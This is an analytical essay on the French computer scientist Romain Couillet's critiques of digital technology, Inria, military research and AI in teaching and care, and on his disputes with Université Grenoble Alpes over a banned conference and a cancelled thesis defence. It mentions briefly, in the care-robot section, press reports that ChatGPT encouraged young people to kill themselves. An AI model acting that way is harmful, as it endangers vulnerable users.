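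The university replied that accepting this charge would mean ending all research with any possible practical use. The same reply applies to Couillet if he means that public researchers should never help industry. Inria's own argument, made by Pellat (2022) in *Le soutien à la création entrepreneuriale dans la deeptech numérique*, is that nobody can use a computer science result as it stands, so somebody has to build a product and then a company to launch it. Companies did not control the institute's budget either, since contract research brought in only 2.47% of it in 2016, and the auditors wanted more. None of this answers the narrower charge that the tomato researchers had not concerned themselves with the consequences.

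### Research and the military

In *Aux IArmes citoyens !* Couillet starts with the restricted-zone signs on the LIG's doors, which threatened trespassers with prosecution. He and a colleague replaced theirs with a rainbow flag and the words "Zone d'ouverture d'esprit" (zone of open-mindedness). Within a day the head of the laboratory came to tell them that the signs were for their own safety. Couillet says that doctoral students who added an angrier poster faced threats to their grants, and that as far as he knows no other colleague complained.

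The signs are weak evidence of military work. According to the definition he quotes from Wikipedia, restricted zones protect research against four kinds of risk, the first being harm to the nation's economic interests, so a laboratory with no defence contracts could qualify. The defence grant that paid for one of his students to write a thesis on stealth materials is better evidence, and Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) has a section on "Inria Défense et Sécurité". He also repeats a colleague's story that researchers at an open day at GIPSA-lab, the signal-processing laboratory, proudly told children that a drone had flapping wings so that the enemy would not notice it.

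Couillet concludes that computer scientists who call their work neutral are hiding behind the word. He adds in a footnote to *Éléphants numériques et tours d'ivoire* that essentially all computing technology is dual-use, meaning both civilians and armies can use it. That is plausible for general-purpose methods, but the label then can't help anyone choose between projects. If hospital scheduling and drone guidance are both dual-use, a researcher who wants to avoid harm has to ask who is paying, what the system is for and who is likely to get it.

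Someone who favours European defence can accept that research is not neutral and still draw the opposite conclusion to Couillet's. Ukrainian and other European engineers need to know about drones and secure networks if Ukraine is to resist Russia and Europe is to depend less on American weapons. They also have good reason to keep hostile states from copying their work. According to Lartail and colleagues, independence was part of Inria's purpose from its creation in 1967. Couillet mocks the idea that a sheet of paper would stop a terrorist, but he also says the building already requires badges, so the paper is not the only barrier.

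A cruder version of this case is that if French scientists refuse, less scrupulous countries will do the research anyway. À contretemps' *La fulgurance Grothendieck* raises this objection and rightly rejects it, because every country can say the same about every other and so justify any weapon. The argument from self-defence is harder to dismiss. Couillet invited a journalist who had returned from Ukraine to his debate on AI and weapons, yet his column doesn't say how a country under attack should defend itself without such research. His complaint that the laboratory accepted the new regime with hardly any discussion is more convincing.

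### ChatGPT in class, robots in care

In *Le grand remplacement des profs*, a column from late April 2026 whose title jokingly adapts a far-right slogan about immigration, Couillet describes what he would like teaching to be. Every year he spends 72 hours teaching functional programming to a class of computer science undergraduates. He thinks the content is neither useful nor interesting, but he values the time, which he uses to let students learn at their own pace, help one another and leave nobody behind. After a few weeks, he says, the students usually feel safe in the group and are glad to meet.

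In 2026 it did not. At the first practical session, on 15 January, a student had to write a function giving the number of days in each month. Before he had finished typing its name, an AI assistant in his text editor supplied the whole answer. He was annoyed because he had never asked for the assistant, and he eventually learned from ChatGPT how to turn it off. Others let the software do the exercise. Couillet proposed that students should ask a neighbour first, then the teacher, and ChatGPT last. Everyone agreed, but nearly everyone kept a ChatGPT window open. After one week attendance fell from 20 to 5. By late April two students were left, and no students came to one session.

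These are one teacher's observations of one optional class. He has no comparison group and gives no marks, so his statement that "personne n'apprend plus rien" (nobody learns anything any more) is a guess. He also suggests other reasons why students stay away: they see little point in learning a programming language when AI writes the code and jobs are disappearing, and even less in attending a class that nobody else attends. He documents the loss of the group well, and an exam would not measure that loss.

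Couillet refused to impose any binding rule on his students' use of AI because he thought it would be wrong for computer scientists to forbid a poison they had made themselves. This is consistent with his ideas about education, but it means his class tested the combination of AI and almost complete freedom to use it. The class therefore cannot show how students would learn if a teacher decided when and how they used AI.

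In *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle* he makes a similar complaint about care. One of his examples is SPRING, a project led by Inria in Grenoble that received €8.3 million to develop humanoid robots for geriatric services. He reads the project's report on 2020 to 2024 critically. Some participants liked the robot's answers, but others found it frustrating or its replies irrelevant, and patients preferred to deal with people. Residents and staff worried about being filmed, and participants feared that robots would dehumanise care. The project team proposed to improve the design, teach staff about robots and set up sound procedures for informed consent, which Couillet calls manufacturing consent.

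He is unfair about consent, because a sound procedure lets a patient refuse. He also knows about the complaints only because the researchers recorded them, as they should in a trial. His stronger criticism is that, in his account, all the proposals lead to more robots. In a useful trial, the researchers would state in advance what result would end the project, and would compare the robot with spending the same money on staff. At an illustrative €50,000 a year for each carer, €8.3 million would pay for about 33 carers for five years.

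His other example, a three-day workshop on designing robots to support students' mental health, is weaker. Couillet sets it beside press reports that ChatGPT had encouraged young people to kill themselves. Those reports are a reason for caution, but he does not show that the workshop's robots would work in the same way. A foreign doctoral student he met is a more telling example. She wanted to work in health care and ended up designing an AI-based "serious game" for health professionals. "I work with AI but I hate it !" she told him. Couillet says this happens because only projects involving AI can get money.

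### Proof and good sense

*Science sans Bon Sens* turns these complaints into an argument about science as a whole. The title plays on Rabelais's line that science without conscience is only the ruin of the soul. Couillet begins by saying that his text contains no axiom, theorem or proof, and is therefore worthless.

He argues that science supplied the means of the present destruction, from nuclear weapons to petrochemicals and AI. Its method could not prevent this, because it tests how researchers reach a result, not why they want it. He cites the philosopher Simone Weil, who distinguished science from the spirit of science. By his account she admired Hitler's skill in method, and he himself calls Nazi propaganda "un modèle de méthode scientifique". He also draws on Anders's gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. Because of this gap, another figure for the carbon emissions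 of an email, or for deaths in drone attacks, will not change what a researcher does. In his view, people must feel something before they act, which is why Aristotle's rhetoric appeals to emotion and character as well as reason, and why Baucher's thesis mocks its readers.

Couillet draws on Spinoza to say what should guide science. He reads Spinoza's God as reason joined to *conatus*, the striving of living things to go on living, and suggests that in secular terms this is simply good sense. He finds this good sense in technocritique activists who investigate, gather information and criticise their own criticism, and he considers it at least as valuable as the scientific method.

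The example of Hitler weakens Couillet's argument, because Nazi propaganda worked largely through emotion and the speaker's authority, two means of persuasion that Couillet wants to bring back. If the example shows that method without ethics is dangerous, it also shows that rhetoric without proof is.

Good sense also cannot settle a dispute about facts. The head of the computer science faculty told Couillet that digital technology would last another 500 or 1,000 years. Couillet is sure that it will not, and each thinks the other absurd. To make progress, they would need evidence on metals, energy and the supply of chips, and they would have to agree beforehand on what would prove one of them wrong. The figure of 85% for failed start-ups also needs evidence, though it may well look like good sense to a reader who already distrusts Inria. Couillet partly admits the need for evidence when he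 praises activists because their information is sometimes more reliable than that of scientists or companies, since somebody can only know this by checking the information.

His argument is stronger on what to study and when to stop. Whether a laboratory should work on combat drones cannot be settled by experiment, and the choice often depends on money and habit. Couillet objects that people without doctorates have no say in these choices. But they have not chosen to rely on the activists' good sense either, so by his own reasoning some public procedure is needed, and he does not propose one in the essay.

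### Degrowth from inside Inria

Quinton left her first field at about the same time as Couillet but has taken a different course. She worked on mathematical methods for checking real-time computer systems until 2018, when she turned to the environmental effects of digital technology. She titled her talk *Quelle recherche en informatique une fois qu'on a compris l'effet rebond ?* (Quinton, 2024), or roughly "What computing research is still worth doing once you have understood the rebound effect?" In her outline, she writes that redirecting one's research is fine, "mais vers quoi ?" (but towards what?), and that computer scientists know nothing about the social study of science.

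She now leads an Inria and LIG team called ADN (*Anthropocène, Décroissance et Numérique*). *Décroissance*, or degrowth, means a planned and democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries that also aims to reduce inequality and improve well-being. ADN lists "dedigitization" among its subjects on its website, which is close to Couillet's idea of dismantling. Valentin Girard, first author of the protocol Couillet helped write, is doing his doctorate there.

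Quinton describes computing under degrowth as "undone science", a sociologists' term for unfunded research that citizens' groups think worth doing. One of her team's doctoral students, Ludmila Courtillat--Piazza, asks what would happen if operators stopped replacing mobile-phone base stations. The question is unorthodox, but she studies it with standard mathematics called stochastic geometry, in which stations are modelled as randomly scattered points to calculate how well they serve the people around them. In the simplest such model, the average distance to the nearest station is inversely proportional to the square root of station density, so losing half the stations increases that distance by about 41%. How people would live with such a network is a question for sociologists.

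When Couillet advertised an internship on digital de-escalation, by contrast, he ruled out demonstrations and referendums as pretty utopias and invited students to connect the history of struggles against technology with current events, including cyberattacks and the burning of 5G masts. Both projects involve imagining a network in decline, but a town can use Courtillat--Piazza's to learn what it would lose, and other researchers can check the answer.

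Quinton agrees with Couillet that science is not neutral and that facts and values are tangled together in these questions, but she draws more careful conclusions. She argues that experts should not decide alone, but that not all opinions are equally valuable, and that lists of good practices don't replace thinking about why one chose them. She advises colleagues to submit to peer review as far as possible. Her own team assumes that economic growth is unlikely to be decoupled from environmental harm, and that a desirable society without growth is possible. It states these premises openly, so a critic can dispute them without having to reject the mathematics.

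Couillet considers ADN a local green alibi. ADN and STEEP, a team that works on sustainability, are 2 of the 23 teams he counts at Inria in Grenoble, and he doubts that they will change national strategy. One of ADN's founders told him that Inria's chief executive would like another word for the D. However, Persyval, a research programme at Université Grenoble Alpes, has made Quinton joint coordinator of a research area on digital technology, the environment and society, which gives the subject a recognised place. Still, Couillet's criticism will hold until Inria can name a project that it dropped or redesigned because of such a team's findings.

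## Conflicts with the university and the spread of his views

Couillet lost his place in an Inria-linked team after his column on the institute's start-ups. In the months that followed, he clashed with his university over an internship, a conference and finally a doctoral thesis. Nearly all the detail about these disputes comes from Couillet, who reports what his superiors said in private meetings and chose which lines of the university's documents to quote.

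### The team and the internship

In *Éléphants numériques et tours d'ivoire*, Couillet writes that Inria's management reacted badly to the column. After he had an unpleasant meeting with the head of his team, Inria had him removed from the team. He kept his professorship and stayed in the LIG as an "électron libre" (a free agent), and his superiors then summoned him again to decide what to do with him. In *Aux IArmes citoyens !* he reports that he was also excluded from a mailing list of local AI researchers.

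Couillet says that people at these meetings objected only to how he had written the column, not to its content. If so, his superiors missed their best reply, since the column's headline figure of 85% failure does not hold up. They did have some reason to object to the form, because a team depends on some trust and colleagues who appear in a newspaper under their initials can't easily reply. But by removing him without disputing the facts, Inria made it easier for him to claim that it was really objecting to them.

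A few weeks later he advertised the internship on digital de-escalation to master's students, and seven applied. The internship's subject matter included sabotage, and its title contained the phrase "moyens pratiques de s'opposer au technomonde" (practical ways of opposing the techno-world) and "deeds not words", the slogan of the British suffragettes, some of whom broke windows and set fires.

The head of the computer science faculty then called him in and said that many colleagues were worried. As Couillet tells it, the two argued mostly about whether the subject was computer science, and very little about sabotage. The head said that the subject matched nothing in the faculty's courses. Couillet replied that he already taught it, to students who all approved. The head answered that millions of people had bought records by the pop singer Sheila and nobody had bought those of the singer-songwriter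 Georges Brassens. The head added that the faculty owed its students the computer science that the institution recognised.

The head was right that popularity does not settle what a faculty should teach, but his own criterion is hardly better, because what an institution recognises changes over time. Sabotage was the more serious difficulty. Historians study machine-breaking without taking part in it, and a computer scientist can study an attack on a network to understand how the network fails. But the advertisement offered practical means of opposition and expressed a preference for deeds over words, so it was unclear whether the student would study such acts or prepare them. Couillet could have made this clear in one sentence. He does not say whether any of the seven got the place.

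### The banned conference

Couillet and others spent several weeks organising a conference on the links between Grenoble's computer science laboratories and war. On the morning of 22 January 2026, less than three hours before the conference was due to start, the head of the LIG handed Couillet an order banning it, signed by the university's president, Yassine Lakhnech.

In the lines Couillet quotes, Lakhnech relies on his police powers over the campus and calls the conference a "manifestation susceptible de troubler l'ordre public" (an event likely to disturb public order). He also objects that the organisers had invited activist groups with no link to any scientific approach. The order named Couillet three times, so he withdrew and left the decision to the others. They chose to meet outdoors, but it was raining and the university's security staff invited them in. About thirty people took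 part, while about a hundred researchers walked past a banner reading "l'UGA censure" (the university censors) on the way to their offices.

If this account is accurate, there was little reason to fear disorder. French courts have long required strong justification for such bans. In the leading case, from 1933, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, struck down a mayor's ban on a lecture by the writer René Benjamin because the mayor could have kept order by other means. In Grenoble, the guards evidently thought they could keep order if the meeting was held indoors. Lakhnech may have known of a threat that Couillet doesn't mention, but he would have needed one to justify a complete ban.

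The objection to the guests is a separate argument. A university does not have to lend its rooms to everyone, and it can reasonably prefer speakers who show their evidence. But a rule that guests must follow a scientific approach, if applied evenly, would also exclude many company presentations and most politicians. The earlier afternoon on AI and weapons, whose guests included activists, had gone ahead in the same building.

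There were many arguments about wording in the week before the ban. One manager told Couillet that colleagues found his poster aggressive. He asked whether they were less shocked by what he says was a local laboratory's work with Israeli aviation on drone technology. He was also told that a title about "dual-use technologies" and war would have won applause, which he considers hypocritical. The milder title would have been accurate by his own account, since he says that nearly all computing is dual-use, and it might have saved the event. But it would have left out the organisers' main point, that laboratories in Grenoble in particular had a part in war.

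### The thesis and the cancelled defence

Couillet supervised Achille Baucher's computer science thesis on digital de-escalation. According to Couillet's summary, Baucher argues that digital technology has sped up the growth of industrial civilisation and so become the lever by which that civilisation destroys the world. In one chapter, Baucher attacks the online research ethics courses that doctoral students must take. In another, Baucher goes from office to office in the IMAG building asking what people do there, and concludes that it is a factory of servile minds. The text is mocking and gives no explicit references.

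The university stopped the defence at the last minute. The national order of 25 May 2016, which governs French doctorates, divides the responsibility among several people. The table lists their roles alongside Couillet's account.

| Stage | Who acts under the national rules | Baucher's thesis, as Couillet reports it |
|---|---|---|
| During the thesis | A monitoring committee meets the student each year | In favour |
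| Before the defence | At least two reviewers write reports on the manuscript | In favour |
| Permission to defend | The head of the university decides, after the doctoral school gives its opinion | Refused |
| Award of the degree | A jury questions the candidate in public and deliberates | All members wanted the defence to take place, but it had no official session |

The refusal therefore came from the people with the formal power to refuse. Couillet blames the university in *Lisez la thèse !* and the computer science doctoral school in *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée*. Both accounts can be true if the president followed the school's advice. Baucher then held his unofficial defence in front of about 150 people, by Couillet's count. When Couillet published his open text on 20 June 2026, the affair had gone on for weeks and the refusal still stood.

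According to Couillet, Lakhnech spoke of possible foreign interference once the press took up the story. Couillet ridicules the idea and mentions no evidence for it. Journalists would probably have covered the dispute without any help from abroad, because the university had cancelled the defence of a thesis at the last minute. The thesis mocked its supervisor's colleagues, and the supervisor had already fallen out with his team, his faculty and his president.

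Couillet's critics included degrowth scientists, who wrote a blog post titled "pourquoi Romain Couillet n'est plus un collègue ?" (why is Romain Couillet no longer a colleague?). He dismisses it as the work of right-thinking believers in science. He gives more space to objections from colleagues. Some would not have authorised the defence, because they doubted that the manuscript was scientific. Others thought the doctoral school should have warned Baucher earlier, or replied that checking whether a thesis is computer science is the school's job.

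### Whether the thesis could earn a computing doctorate

The subject alone should not have ruled it out. Doctoral students in Quinton's team are already writing theses on computing under degrowth, and the university rewards work of this general kind. Université Grenoble Alpes' press release *Production scientifique* (2026) reports on the degree ceremony of 9 June, held in the same month as the quarrel over Baucher. The university celebrated 637 new doctors and gave prizes to 13 of them. Three prizes were for theses that cover at least two clearly different specialities. Another was for a contribution to "transformation écologique", which the university defines to include social and cultural change as well as technology.

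In the same press release, the university praises its doctors for bringing original solutions to companies and academia, cites their patents and an employment rate above 93% three years after the degree, and names the digital transition as one of its three main aims. Baucher's thesis offers nothing of this sort, and its conclusion, which calls for the closure of a computer science building, was awkward for the university. That is no ground for refusal, because a university that only accepted theses in line with its strategy could not learn that the strategy was wrong. Couillet suspects that the officials' unspoken, perhaps unconscious, purpose was to avoid discussing what Baucher had written. He has no direct evidence of their motives, and the manuscript's form gave them a simpler reason for refusal.

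Université Grenoble Alpes' guide for doctoral students, *Préparer le dépôt de ma thèse*, describes a thesis as scientific writing that involves "originalité, validité, intégrité". Baucher had trouble with all three. Couillet says that the manuscript contains nothing new and that Baucher freely admits it. He means this as a provocation, since the destruction he describes should be obvious to everybody. Taken literally, it means the thesis lacks one of the qualities on which the national rules ask a jury to judge it. Couillet may also be understating his student's originality. A systematic account of how researchers in one laboratory explain their work could well be new, if Baucher recorded whom he asked, what he asked them and how he chose which answers to report.

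Validity and integrity both depend on references. Couillet says critics who claim the thesis has no references cannot have read it, but in *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée* he explains that the text is drowned in references without stating any of them. He means that a reader who knows Ellul, Marcuse and Anders will recognise their ideas. Other readers can't tell which ideas are Baucher's own or check whether he understood his sources. The university's guide also covers plagiarism, and a candidate who names no sources can be accused of it even if he did not intend to deceive.

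Couillet defends the missing references as a choice between the art of persuasion and the coldness of axioms, proofs and theorems. Most academic fields fit neither description. Historians and philosophers, for example, prove no theorems but still cite their sources and answer objections. Baucher could have added a bibliography and kept his humour and his appeal to the emotions. Couillet's view that facts alone do not move people is a reason to write well, but it doesn't justify omitting the sources.

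On the other hand, Cambridge awarded Ludwig Wittgenstein a doctorate in 1929 for the *Tractatus*, even though he wrote in its preface that he gave no sources and claimed no novelty in its details. But philosophers had been discussing the book for years by then, and his examiners, Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore, knew it well. The case shows that expert examiners can recognise a serious work in an odd form, though the form may still matter.

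It is harder to say whether the thesis belongs to computer science. Couillet writes that researchers like Baucher get sent from one doctoral school to the next because their work fits "aucun thème" (no theme), and that this is how science excludes them. If every school can refuse a critical study of computing because it belongs somewhere else, nobody will examine one. The usual remedy would have been a joint thesis with philosophy or sociology, which would have given Baucher examiners who knew the technocritique authors and would probably have obliged him to cite them.

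### Who should decide

The argument for leaving the decision to the jury is that its members have read the manuscript and know the field, whereas a president or head of school may be protecting the institution. Couillet says that many scientists and defenders of academic freedom supported Baucher. Their concern is understandable, because the thesis attacked the laboratory and university whose officials blocked it. Under national rules, the head of the university appoints both the reviewers and the jury, which makes the refusal look even stranger. Any objection to their suitability should have been raised when the university approved them.

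The university also has an argument, since a doctorate carries its name and the name of a discipline, and other people rely on both. A supervisor with strong views can suggest examiners who share them, which makes a unanimous verdict weaker evidence of the thesis's quality. The doctoral school gives its opinion partly to catch such cases. Without a minimum standard for everyone, a jury that liked a manuscript's politics could approve work that the same school would reject from any other student.

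These arguments can be reconciled if the doctoral school enforces requirements of form, such as a bibliography and a description of methods, and the jury judges the content. The school would have to apply its requirements while students still have time to add references, for example in the second year, rather than days before the defence. The fairest criticism of the school therefore came from the colleagues who said it should have warned Baucher. The university could also have taken the milder course of letting the defence go ahead, after which the jury could have asked for corrections or refused the degree. Its guide allows for this by providing for one deposit of the thesis before the defence and another of the definitive version.

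Going by Couillet's account, the university handled the case badly, though it had good reasons to doubt the manuscript. That judgement depends on the reviewers' reports being as favourable as he says. If a reviewer had asked for references and Baucher had declined to add any, the university's refusal would look much more reasonable.

Couillet relies on the judgement of scientific peers when he cites the unanimous opinion of the jury and the reviewers as proof that the university was wrong, yet in the essay he rates the scientific method no higher than the good sense of activists. He expects the reply that without science there would be only arbitrary power. The university used similar language at the June ceremony, under the heading "La science comme rempart contre l'obscurantisme" (science as a bulwark against obscurantism). Couillet answers that Donald Trump and his allies like science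 but are selective about the fields in which they allow unwelcome truths, and that companies and states already make arbitrary choices when they decide what to fund. Both points are fair and show that science can serve the powerful. They also explain why Baucher needed rules that bind a university president, and much of the protection he could claim came from the ordinary procedure of reviewers and a jury.

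### Who has taken up his ideas

Couillet thinks scientists have unusual power to spread ideas because they have time, a habit of investigation, a political freedom rare in other jobs, and "énormes sphères d'influences" (enormous spheres of influence) in classes and lecture halls. His students seem to be his most receptive audience. Seven applied for the internship, some with passionate letters, and the course on backing out of digital technology has thirty students. Both groups are small, and the internship applicants probably agreed with him already.

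Evidence of his effect on colleagues is much harder to find. The academic works closest to his programme are Baucher's thesis and the 2025 protocol for giving up digital tools, but he supervised the thesis and co-signed the protocol. No Tech Magazine's reprint from the "AI-ceberg" article shows that his writing had reached readers outside the university by 2023, but he had not yet called for the chip factories to close.

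The growth of similar research in Grenoble is not good evidence of his influence either, because Quinton changed subject three years before he did. She and Éric Tannier set up the SEnS workshops, where researchers discuss the impacts of their own work, and she and Clément Marquet started a working group on the environmental politics of digital technology. Couillet joined a movement that other French computer scientists had already begun. He has taken a more radical position within it, and the blog post about him suggests that this has lost him some support among people who share his aims.

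The activist groups STopMicro, the Groupe Grothendieck and the Observatoire des armements also brought their own research to Couillet's afternoon on AI and weapons. He rates activists' information highly, and seems to learn from them at least as much as they learn from him. He can offer them a professor's standing and access to the building, though the ban of January 2026 showed how easily the university could restrict that access.

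The Baucher affair brought Couillet more attention than anything else he has done in Grenoble, but he complained that people were arguing about the doctoral school, the supervisor and the rules of science, and ignoring what the thesis says about digital technology. He ended his open text with a link to the manuscript.
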